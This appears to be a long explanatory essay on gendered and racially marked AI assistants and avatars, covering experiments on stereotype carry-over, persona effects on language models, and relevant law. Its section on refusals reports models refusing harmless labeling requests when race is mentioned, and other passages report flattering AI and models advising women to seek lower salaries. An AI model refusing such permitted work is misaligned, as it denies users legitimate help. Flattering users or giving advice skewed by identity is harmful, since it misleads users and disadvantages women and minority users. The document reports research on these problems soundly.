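A designer can give everyone the same avatar, match the avatar to the user, let users choose, or leave out the human figure. The table uses the dental experiment's four averages to estimate roughly what the first two options would achieve, assuming equal numbers of men and women.

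| Avatar policy | Women | Men | Average likelihood of following the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman for everyone | 6.37 | 6.28 | 6.33 |
| A man for everyone | 6.69 | 6.10 | 6.40 |
| The patient's own gender | 6.37 | 6.10 | 6.24 |
| The opposite gender | 6.69 | 6.28 | 6.49 |

Giving each patient an avatar of their own gender would have been the worst policy, because both groups responded less well to those avatars. Giving each patient an avatar of the opposite gender would have been the best, but it scores only 0.09 points higher on a seven-point scale than giving everyone a male avatar. Even if the averages are exactly right, which is unlikely, a clinic would gain very little from tailoring the avatar, and it would have to ask or guess each patient's gender.

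Using a single avatar is cheap and treats everyone alike, but the designer has to decide whose preferences count. If every user sees a male avatar, women are slightly more likely to follow the dental advice and men slightly less likely. If Benadof and colleagues are right about the cause, the clinic would also be benefiting from the belief that medical authority is male. They warn designers about reinforcing such stereotypes.

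In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) showed videos of one medical avatar to 165 adults over 40 in three countries. Trust did not vary with the viewer's gender, country or education. That is reassuring for the hospital that built the avatar, but a test of only one avatar, whether by researchers or a company, cannot show whether some groups would have liked another more.

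Matching mainly benefits people who find resemblance reassuring, such as the lone women in mixed teams who produced more ideas with a female-sounding agent. It has little support as a general policy. It did not make the virtual-reality coach more likeable or the coaches in ter Stal's home study more satisfying, and matching by race made almost no difference to trust in job interviews. Gender matching also leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. The four gender experiments above excluded ten people in total because they were non-binary, gave another answer or did not state their gender. Designers could match something other than demographics, such as personality. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports that people enjoy a voice assistant more when they relate to its personality.

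Letting users choose from a menu helps people whose tastes differ from those of their group, because a rule based on age or gender would miss them. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of avatars in health applications, most participants disliked artificial voices, but one thought a robot-like voice sounded competent.

Users who choose their own avatar may not pick the one that will help them most. The women in the dental experiment rated the male and female presenters about equally but were more willing to follow the man's instructions. If they had chosen from a menu, many would presumably have picked the woman and followed the instructions a little less faithfully. Benadof and colleagues suggest that choosing might make patients feel more in control, but nobody in their experiment got to choose. Since preferences changed in ter Stal's home study, a company that offers a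 menu should also make it easy to switch later.

In the negotiation over the shirt, women were more satisfied with the chat box and men with the animated seller, so leaving out the human figure would have made women more satisfied and men less. In Straßmann's study, the voice without a body came second for trust among both older people and students, while every other design scored 2.62 or less with one of the two groups. An application for older people might do better with the cartoon human, if its high scores hold up in a larger study. A bank with customers of all ages has more reason to start with the plain voice, because it is the least likely to put either group off.

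## Whether stereotypes carry over to real people

Ratings of Emma and James by the bank's customers measure how people react to avatars. UNESCO's objection to obedient female assistants concerns how those customers later treat real women.

Carry-over is a change in how someone sees or treats people that results from dealing with a gendered or racially marked machine. In Emma's case, a customer would later think or act differently towards real women because of Emma's apparent gender. If he is short with a female cashier after a week of using Emma, that counts as carry-over only if he would have been more patient after a week with James or the blue circle.

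Much of the evidence that people cite to show that stereotypes carry over to real people does not establish this. *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022) covers work by Ashley Martin and Malia Mason, who concluded that gendered technology reinforces harmful stereotypes and makes people fonder of the product. But they measured stereotypes about the products, and an owner can see a female-voiced speaker as typically feminine without changing their mind about women.

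The word "reinforce" is also ambiguous. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* calls the female default "a design choice that reinforces existing stereotypes". This could mean that assistants make people more sexist, or that sexist beliefs would have faded faster without them. Questioning users only before and after they use an assistant would miss the second effect, so any good test needs a comparison group.

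Researchers treat it as an open question whether stereotypes carry over from AI assistants to real people. UKRI's project on conversational assistants set out to explore this question through psychological studies. Madeleine Steeds of University College Dublin, who studies how voice assistants affect stereotypical views of gender, gave a talk called "Is Alexa Perpetuating Sexism?", according to ADAPT Centre's *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*.

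### How a machine could change views of people

The simplest way stereotypes could carry over to real people is through repeated association. Each time a woman's voice accepts an order, the listener's mental link between women and service may grow slightly stronger. If so, the effect should build up over thousands of exchanges and reach everyone who hears them, including polite users and children who never give an order. Adults who have heard female assistants for a decade should change very little after hearing one more.

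Critics also worry that users who bark commands at Alexa and interrupt it without it objecting may get into the habit of treating people the same way. If so, their manners would change more than their beliefs, and only users who are rude to the assistant would be affected. There would be no reason to expect women to suffer most unless users connect the habit with female voices. If users become curt with everybody because the machine always obeys, giving it a male voice would not help.

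Supporters of expert avatars assume that users learn from examples. If so, bad mortgage advice from Emma can lower users' opinion of women's financial judgement, just as good advice can raise it. The assistant's quality should therefore matter as much as its gender, and the effect should be largest among people who know few women in finance.

All three routes could apply to race. For example, a company that used dark-skinned avatars only for warehouse enquiries would expose users to an association between dark skin and warehouse work, and a company whose Black avatar gave poor service would expose them to a negative example of a Black service worker.

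What a machine says or does can affect how people see or treat one another. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that flattering AI made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others. In the 2021 study that Lima and Morisseau cite, a robot's feminist behaviour reduced gender bias among boys. In both cases people were responding to what the machine said or did, whereas the carry-over claim requires a voice, name or face to have an effect of its own.

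There is limited evidence that an assistant's voice brings stereotypes to mind, which it would have to do before it could strengthen them. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* tested male, female and gender-ambiguous voices in two online experiments with 140 and 397 people. The findings were mixed, and the voice had small effects.

### Jennifer, Charles and the hidden cards

Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, used a card game to test directly whether stereotypes carry over to real people. Players faced 35 cards, of which three were worth 10, 24 and 40 tokens, at ten cents a token. Only the 10-token card was face up. Players could pay for a chance of finding the best card, and a 60 per cent chance cost 9 tokens. A successful search turned over every card, so the player could take the 40-token card. Players could instead let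 an assistant search for free, but it took the 24-token card if it succeeded and the 10-token card if it failed.

A player working alone does best by buying the 60 per cent chance, which is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 − 9 = 19 tokens on average. An assistant that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 10 = 21.2 tokens, and one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is worth 18.4. Players should therefore use the better assistant and work alone instead of using the worse one, whatever the assistants are called.

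In the first experiment, 660 people played with a virtual assistant or with a human whose searches the researchers had recorded earlier. The assistant was named Jennifer or Charles, or had no name. With the worse assistant, players relied more on the human Charles than on the human Jennifer (61.7 against 53.9 per cent of rounds), but less on the virtual Charles than on the virtual Jennifer (57.7 against 62.4 per cent). When the researchers accounted for each player making ten such choices, neither name differed significantly from having no name, so this reversal is only suggestive. If it is real, it suggests that people hold separate stereotypes about men and about software with a man's name, which counts against carry-over.

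After playing with both the better and the worse assistant, players took a short implicit association test, which uses reaction speeds to estimate whether someone links women or men more readily with pleasant words. Players who had met the better Jennifer first were about 46 percentage points more likely to favour women on the test than those who had met the worse one first. Meeting the better Charles first shifted players towards men by about as much.

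This shift is implausibly large for a card game in which a name was the only sign of gender, so it is weaker evidence of carry-over than it first appears. Players whose virtual assistant had no name also shifted towards women, by 42 points. Yang and colleagues point out that most virtual assistants are presented as female, which might explain that result, but it cannot explain the 46-point shift in the same direction among players with nameless human assistants.

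The second experiment, with 637 new players, is better suited to the question. Each player spent ten rounds with either the better or the worse version of the virtual assistant. They then chose one of four human assistants, Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas or Richard, for another ten rounds, knowing that all were equally good. The table shows how many chose a woman after playing with the worse virtual assistant.

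| Virtual assistant's name | All players | Women only |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | 63.1% | 52.5% |
| Charles | 69.6% | 73.1% |
| No name | 63.3% | 43.6% |

The differences in the "all players" column and among players who had used the better assistant could easily be chance. Men's choices did not change significantly in any condition, but women who had played with a bad Charles were much more likely to choose a woman afterwards. Each group had only 39 to 52 women, and this was the only significant result among twelve comparisons with the nameless assistant. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it fits the idea that people learn from a bad example.

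It does not support UNESCO's argument. If female assistants strengthen the link between women and service, players who had used Jennifer should have been more likely to pick a woman for the job. Compared with an unnamed assistant, "Jennifer" raised the share who picked a woman by about 1 percentage point among players who had the worse assistant and 8.5 points among those who had the better one, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. The true effect could be zero or as large as 20 points.

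The choice is also hard to interpret. More than 60 per cent of players chose a woman overall, which could reflect either a belief that women make good helpers or trust in women's ability. Even a clear shift in their choices would therefore not show whether players' opinion of women had gone up or down.

### A flattering travel assistant

Critics object to assistants that are both female and submissive. Feuer (2026) tested this combination in *Designed to Please*. The 202 participants planned a trip with a voice assistant that sounded male or female and was either very flattering and agreeable or much less so. Neither the assistant's gender nor its flattery changed participants' gender stereotypes on explicit or implicit measures.

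This undergraduate thesis has not had the scrutiny that a journal article gets. With about 50 people hearing each version, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation between the flattering female voice and any other version. But Feuer assigned participants at random and measured the outcome that critics care about, which many published studies do not. Theses are also a useful source of null results, since journals tend to prefer positive ones.

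Men and women both felt more emotional trust in the voice of their own gender. Men also found the male voice warmer and more reliable, which may be why it was rated warmer overall, contrary to Feuer's prediction. Most of the matching experiments with avatars found no such advantage, so this result needs to be replicated. Even if it holds up, it is a preference about machines that participants probably had before the session began.

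### What a short session cannot detect

These null results make it unlikely that a single chat with a female-sounding assistant greatly changes an adult's view of women, but they are weak evidence about slow changes. The players in Yang's experiments used voice assistants between once a week and once a day on average. A player who had given Alexa five commands a day for five years would have heard it answer about 9,000 times, and ten rounds with Jennifer would add about 0.1 per cent to that total.

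The cues were weak, too. Yang and colleagues used only a name, and participants in Han and colleagues' study rated male and female AI managers differently only when the managers had a face. So a null result for the name "Jennifer" doesn't show that a lifelike avatar would be harmless.

A positive result from one session would need the same caution, because hearing a submissive female voice might bring a stereotype to mind for ten minutes and have no effect the next day. Researchers would have to test people again later to see whether the effect lasts.

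Studies that last for weeks are feasible. In *Exploring Voice Agent Gender in a Running Coach Application*, a University of Waterloo thesis, 18 people ran for three weeks with a voice coach that offered male, female and gender-ambiguous voices. The study explored their reactions to the coach, not their views of women afterwards, and 18 runners would be too few to show whether those views had changed.

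None of these experiments varied race. Davis and colleagues came close to testing whether racial stereotypes carry over to real people in their sales-bot experiment, because they asked participants about those stereotypes before the negotiation. If they had asked again a week later, they could have seen whether a capable Black bot had improved anyone's opinion of Black people.

### An experiment that could settle it

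The bank with Emma and James could run a much better test by randomly assigning each new customer, for at least a year, to Emma, James, the blue circle or an ordinary app with no assistant. The three assistants would use the same language model and instructions. In each assistant group, half the customers would have an assistant that did only routine jobs, such as moving money, and half would have one that also gave mortgage advice. This would show whether an expert Emma has a different effect from a servile one.

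When customers need to talk to a human, the call centre connects them to whoever is free, so whether they get a woman or a man is largely chance. Researchers who did not know which assistant a customer had could score the recordings for interruptions, insults and politeness. If Emma's customers treated female staff worse than male staff, and the gap was wider than among James's customers, the effect of Emma's gender would have carried over to real people. If customers with any assistant were ruder to all staff than customers with none, habit would be the better explanation. If an expert Emma improved the way customers treated female staff, the supporters of expert avatars would be right.

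The test would need to be large, because a slow effect on manners is likely to be small. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with the usual 80 per cent probability would require recorded calls from about 50,000 customers, divided between Emma and James. A large bank has that many customers, but few universities could recruit as many people.

The researchers should also ask customers how they perceive their assistant. Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, found that in a third of the studies they reviewed, researchers changed an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it. Measuring this matters even for the circle, because a supposedly neutral assistant may not be the same control for women and men. Fadaei and colleagues found that women rated language models given "neither masculine nor feminine" instructions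 as slightly more masculine than men did. The comparison between Emma and James is less likely to have this problem.

Customers should be free to switch assistants, but the researchers should still group them by the one the bank first gave them. Otherwise, customers who disliked Emma would drop out of her group, and the study would underestimate the harm she caused. A separate polling company could survey customers' views of women and men without mentioning the bank, since people who guess the purpose may adjust their answers.

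The experiment would add little risk, because companies already choose voices for millions of users without checking the effects. An ethics committee might still object to giving customers a voice that some people suspect is harmful. The bank could test race similarly by giving its assistants faces of different races, but it would have to study video calls or branch visits, because callers often cannot tell an employee's race over the phone.

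Even this experiment could not measure the total effect of female assistants, because James's customers would still hear Siri and Alexa at home. It would measure only the effect of adding one more assistant. The experiment would also leave out children, who may be more impressionable because they are still learning which jobs people associate with women and men. To study them, researchers could randomise the voice of a family's first smart speaker and follow the children for several years.

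## When the assistant itself treats users differently

The bank's experiment would work only if Emma and James gave the same answers to the same questions. Outside an experiment, their answers may differ. A company that wants Emma to sound female may tell the language model that it is a woman, which can change the substance of the answers as well as their tone. A company that matches its assistant to each customer has to know or guess the customer's gender, race or age, and a model that has this information may advise the customer differently.

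### Same question, different identity

Researchers test whether an assistant's persona changes its answers, and whether the user's identity does, by keeping the question fixed and changing only the stated identity. To test the persona, a bank could send the model 1,000 customer questions with "You are a woman" in the instructions, send them again with "You are a man", and count how often the advice differs. To test the customer's identity, the bank would leave the instructions alone and add "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the customer's message.

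The bank should also send each question several times unchanged. Language models often answer the same question differently, and the repeats show how much variation is ordinary. The bank should also try a neutral line such as "You are a person", because any added sentence can change an answer.

Users rarely state their race or gender, so some researchers use subtler clues. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 50 sets of conversations in which the user gives one hint per turn, such as a food or a hobby, and never states an identity. Every conversation ends with the same request for five film recommendations.

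*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as ways of signalling a user's identity, and found that the conclusions about bias depended on which one the researchers used. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), explicit mentions of identity had a strong influence, possibly because the model treats them as requests for tailored answers. A bank that tested its model only with typical men's and women's names could therefore miss a bias that appears when a customer writes "as a woman".

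### Personas and accuracy

Gupta and colleagues showed in 2024 that giving a model a demographic identity could change how well it reasoned about mathematics and logic. Later results are mixed. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues gave four models a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status and tested them on 1,800 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 subjects. Five of 720 comparisons between personas showed a statistically significant difference, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Each comparison used 100 questions, so the experiment would have missed gaps of two or three percentage points but should have detected a large drop in scores.

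Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, found bigger changes when models had to carry out tasks. They gave three models 23 personas and tested them on housework in a simulated home, online shopping, computer commands, database queries and a card game. Race and origin made the most difference in the card game.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
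| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Personas lowered the score in 17 of 18 cases, by up to 26 points, but the ranking by race was not consistent across models. The white persona scored best of the six in DeepSeek and worst in Qwen. Only the persona versions began with a short exchange in which the user assigned the role and the model agreed to help. Some of the loss may come from those extra lines, regardless of the identity assigned.

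Cao and colleagues also see a stereotype in the housework results, where GPT-4o-mini did worse as a man and better as a woman than it did with no persona. The scores move in steps of two points, which suggests a test of 50 tasks. If so, the model completed about 26 tasks with no persona, 23 as a man, 28 as a woman and 29 as a non-binary person. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report no significance tests.

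### Refusals and caricature

Some models refuse harmless requests when the instructions mention race. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models whether, for example, "a Black person" would label a text polite or offensive. On average, the models refused 14.7 per cent of the time when the question mentioned a Black person, 12.3 per cent for a white person and 4.3 per cent for a man. Because the rates for Black and white people were close, any mention of race seems to have triggered the models' safety training.

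The choice of model mattered more than the persona. On offensive texts, one version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 87 per cent of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2 refused at most 2 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma 2, however, refused more often than the first Gemma. These prompts asked about a person without telling the model to act as that person. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), which did assign personas, found that personas mostly reduced refusals in two Chinese models, Qwen and Ernie. A company therefore has to test the specific model it uses.

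Giving a model a persona can also lead it to answer in stereotyped ways. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 300 personas, each combining a race, gender, income and age, and had the models fill in psychological questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness as each persona. The instructions named the persona's race but mentioned no personality traits. In all three models, Asian men scored 5 to 12 points higher on submissiveness than white men, on a scale from 16 to 80, and women scored higher on submissiveness and lower on aggression than men.

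Aggression scores varied by model. Ministral, a French model, scored Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas 21 to 33 points higher than white male ones on a scale from 29 to 145, mostly because its white persona was unusually mild. Qwen scored them 8 to 10 points higher, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. If a company switched its "Ebony" persona from one model to another, her temperament could change without any change to her instructions. But these are questionnaire answers, and a persona that rates itself as submissive may not give way in a conversation.

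In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models write self-descriptions as people from 15 groups. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to produce the most stereotyped text. Although every prompt was in English, the models answered in another language in up to 10.5 per cent of cases when they played a Hispanic person, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other racial groups. A name such as "Ms. Garcia" led to fewer stereotypes than the label "a Hispanic woman".

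Companies can avoid much of this difference in treatment because the software that draws the avatar's face is separate from the model that writes the answers. A bank can show customers a Black woman without mentioning race or gender in the model's instructions. If the bank wants the assistant to introduce itself, it can add just a name to those instructions.

### Salary advice for women and men

Sorokovikova and colleagues found much more bias when the identity belonged to the user. They asked the four models to suggest an opening salary for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver, changing only a line such as "I am a female". They collected 30 replies for each version. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men, and also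 suggested lower salaries for people of colour and Hispanic applicants.

The researchers then combined the identities with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 tests, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee". Few people would describe themselves so fully in one message, but an assistant with memory can collect the same details over months.

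The best-known example from this work is in TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), which reports that ChatGPT's o3 model told a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same profile to ask for $400,000. It is also the least typical example. The study it covers did not include o3 in its salary tests, and a single pair of replies does not show the usual size of the gap.

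Newer models also give men and women different advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on behalf of equally qualified candidates, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, by an average of $1,594 (Llama 3.3) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

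The models also ranked 25 job terms a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which of these terms they associated with a family's breadwinner and which with its carer. The models' priorities for men and women closely followed those associations (a correlation of 0.71).

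One defence is that the models were predicting what people want, since women may on average value flexible work more than men do. Born and colleagues answer that the models had no information about these candidates' families or wishes, so they were applying a group average to individuals. They also argue that workplaces help to form such preferences. The defence is even weaker for the salary figures, because almost everyone who asks for negotiating advice wants higher pay.

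Nobody in either study acted on the advice, so its effect on real pay is unknown. Women who already know the market rate may ignore a low suggestion, but a user sees only her own answer and cannot tell that a man would have received a higher figure.

### What a voice gives away

Speaking to an assistant usually reveals a customer's gender, which a typed message can leave out. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether voice alone changes the answers of models that process speech directly. They collected 1,370 recordings in which women and men of similar age and accent spoke the same words. Eight models then chose which term in a pair, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant" or "logical" and "emotional", better described each speaker.

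Five of the eight models leaned significantly towards the stereotype. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias, with an odds ratio of about 1.9 for jobs. If the bias was the same for both sexes, the model chose the typically female job for about 58 per cent of women's voices and 42 per cent of men's. Two of the other models had only slight biases.

Models that were better at recognising a speaker's sex tended to be more biased, although this pattern comes from only seven models. GPT-4o Audio always declined to name the speaker's sex but still showed a slight bias, so a model can respond to a trait it refuses to state. When the researchers lowered the highest-pitched voices to the pitch of the lowest, the difference in the models' choice of adjectives disappeared, so pitch was part of the cause. The researchers have not tested whether altering customers' voices would make the models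 worse at other things.

The models in the experiment had to describe a speaker, which few customers ask an assistant to do. The results therefore show that the models link voices with stereotypes, but not that a woman who asks Gemini about mortgages gets worse advice than a man.

Holtermann and colleagues argue that speech adds bias of its own. They compared the recordings with written versions of the same words that included a typical man's or woman's name. Gemini's bias about jobs was nearly three times as strong with the recordings as with the text (0.63 against 0.23 on a logarithmic scale), but GPT-4o Audio's was weaker with the recordings (0.09 against 0.40).

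Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, using another set of eight speech models. Most of the stereotyping they found remained when they replaced the recording with a transcript, so they attribute it mainly to the underlying text model. The two teams set different tasks and tested mostly different models, which may explain the disagreement.

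Ambilduke and colleagues also compared voices with written labels. Telling the models in writing that a speaker was elderly, rather than letting them hear the voice, raised the share of stereotypical answers by an average of 20 points. Two models recognised most elderly speakers from their voices and showed little bias, but became the most biased of all once they had the label. A system that matches avatars to customers creates this kind of label. If the bank needs one to choose an avatar, it should keep the label out of the text that the language model receives.

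Written dialect can reveal race in a similar way. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested three models with 15 pairs of sentences that had the same meaning in African American and Standard American English. The models more often assigned jobs such as musician or construction worker to writers of the African American versions, and jobs such as teacher or journalist to writers of the Standard American versions. Fifteen pairs are too few to measure the size of this bias.

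### What people think of being profiled

Holtermann and colleagues also asked 1,000 Americans whether they would still use voice input if they learned that a chatbot inferred traits such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its answers. About 44 per cent said they would avoid voice input. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43 per cent) than among daily users (8 per cent), and women were more hesitant than men.

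A third of respondents also said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, so secret profiling could put off some of the people whom voice is meant to help. But the question about profiling did not mention any benefit, and people often keep using services whose data practices they dislike. It also concerned traits that a company infers without asking, and people who object to that might be happy to state a preference.

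### Matching as sorting

Critics can object that matching avatars to customers sorts people by race or sex, as a shop would if it sent Black customers to a Black salesperson without asking them. The company assumes that a customer's group determines what the customer wants, and it may have guessed the group wrong. The salary studies add a practical objection, since customers may get different advice as well as a different avatar when a model has information about their identity.

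Supporters can reply that some people want a familiar assistant, like the older Black Americans who favoured a Black woman for advice on cancer screening. Patients who look for a doctor of their own race or sex are rarely accused of discrimination. A company can also ask users which assistant they prefer.

A company that asks customers "What is your race?" makes them classify themselves and must then decide what to do with the answer. Asking "Which of these assistants would you like?" avoids both steps and also suits people who don't want an avatar of their own race. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of AI companions, who looked to companions with a racial identity both for familiarity with their own background and for the perspectives of other groups. Always matching users by race would have served only the first of these wishes.

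### What the law covers

Neither European nor American anti-discrimination law mentions avatars, so companies must apply general rules. The European Union's directives on equal treatment by race (2000) and by sex in goods and services (2004) define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation. Two avatars that give the same advice would be hard to challenge under this definition, but women would have a much stronger complaint if they received worse advice because the system had recorded them as women.

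European law is stricter about how a company learns a customer's race. The General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, which would probably cover a system that guessed callers' race from their voices to pick an avatar. The ban does not list sex or age, so guessing those from a voice falls outside it, although data protection law still applies.

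The United States has no single federal law against treating customers differently by sex. Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, guarantees people of every race the same right to make contracts. Some states go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for example, prohibits businesses generally from discriminating by race or sex.

Lenders face tighter federal rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, sex or age, and its implementing regulation generally bars them from asking about an applicant's race or sex in connection with a loan. An American bank therefore can't safely ask mortgage applicants their race to match the avatar to them. It could offer every applicant the same menu of avatars, but a customer's choice may itself hint at race or sex, so the bank should not use that choice in the loan decision or pass it to the language model.
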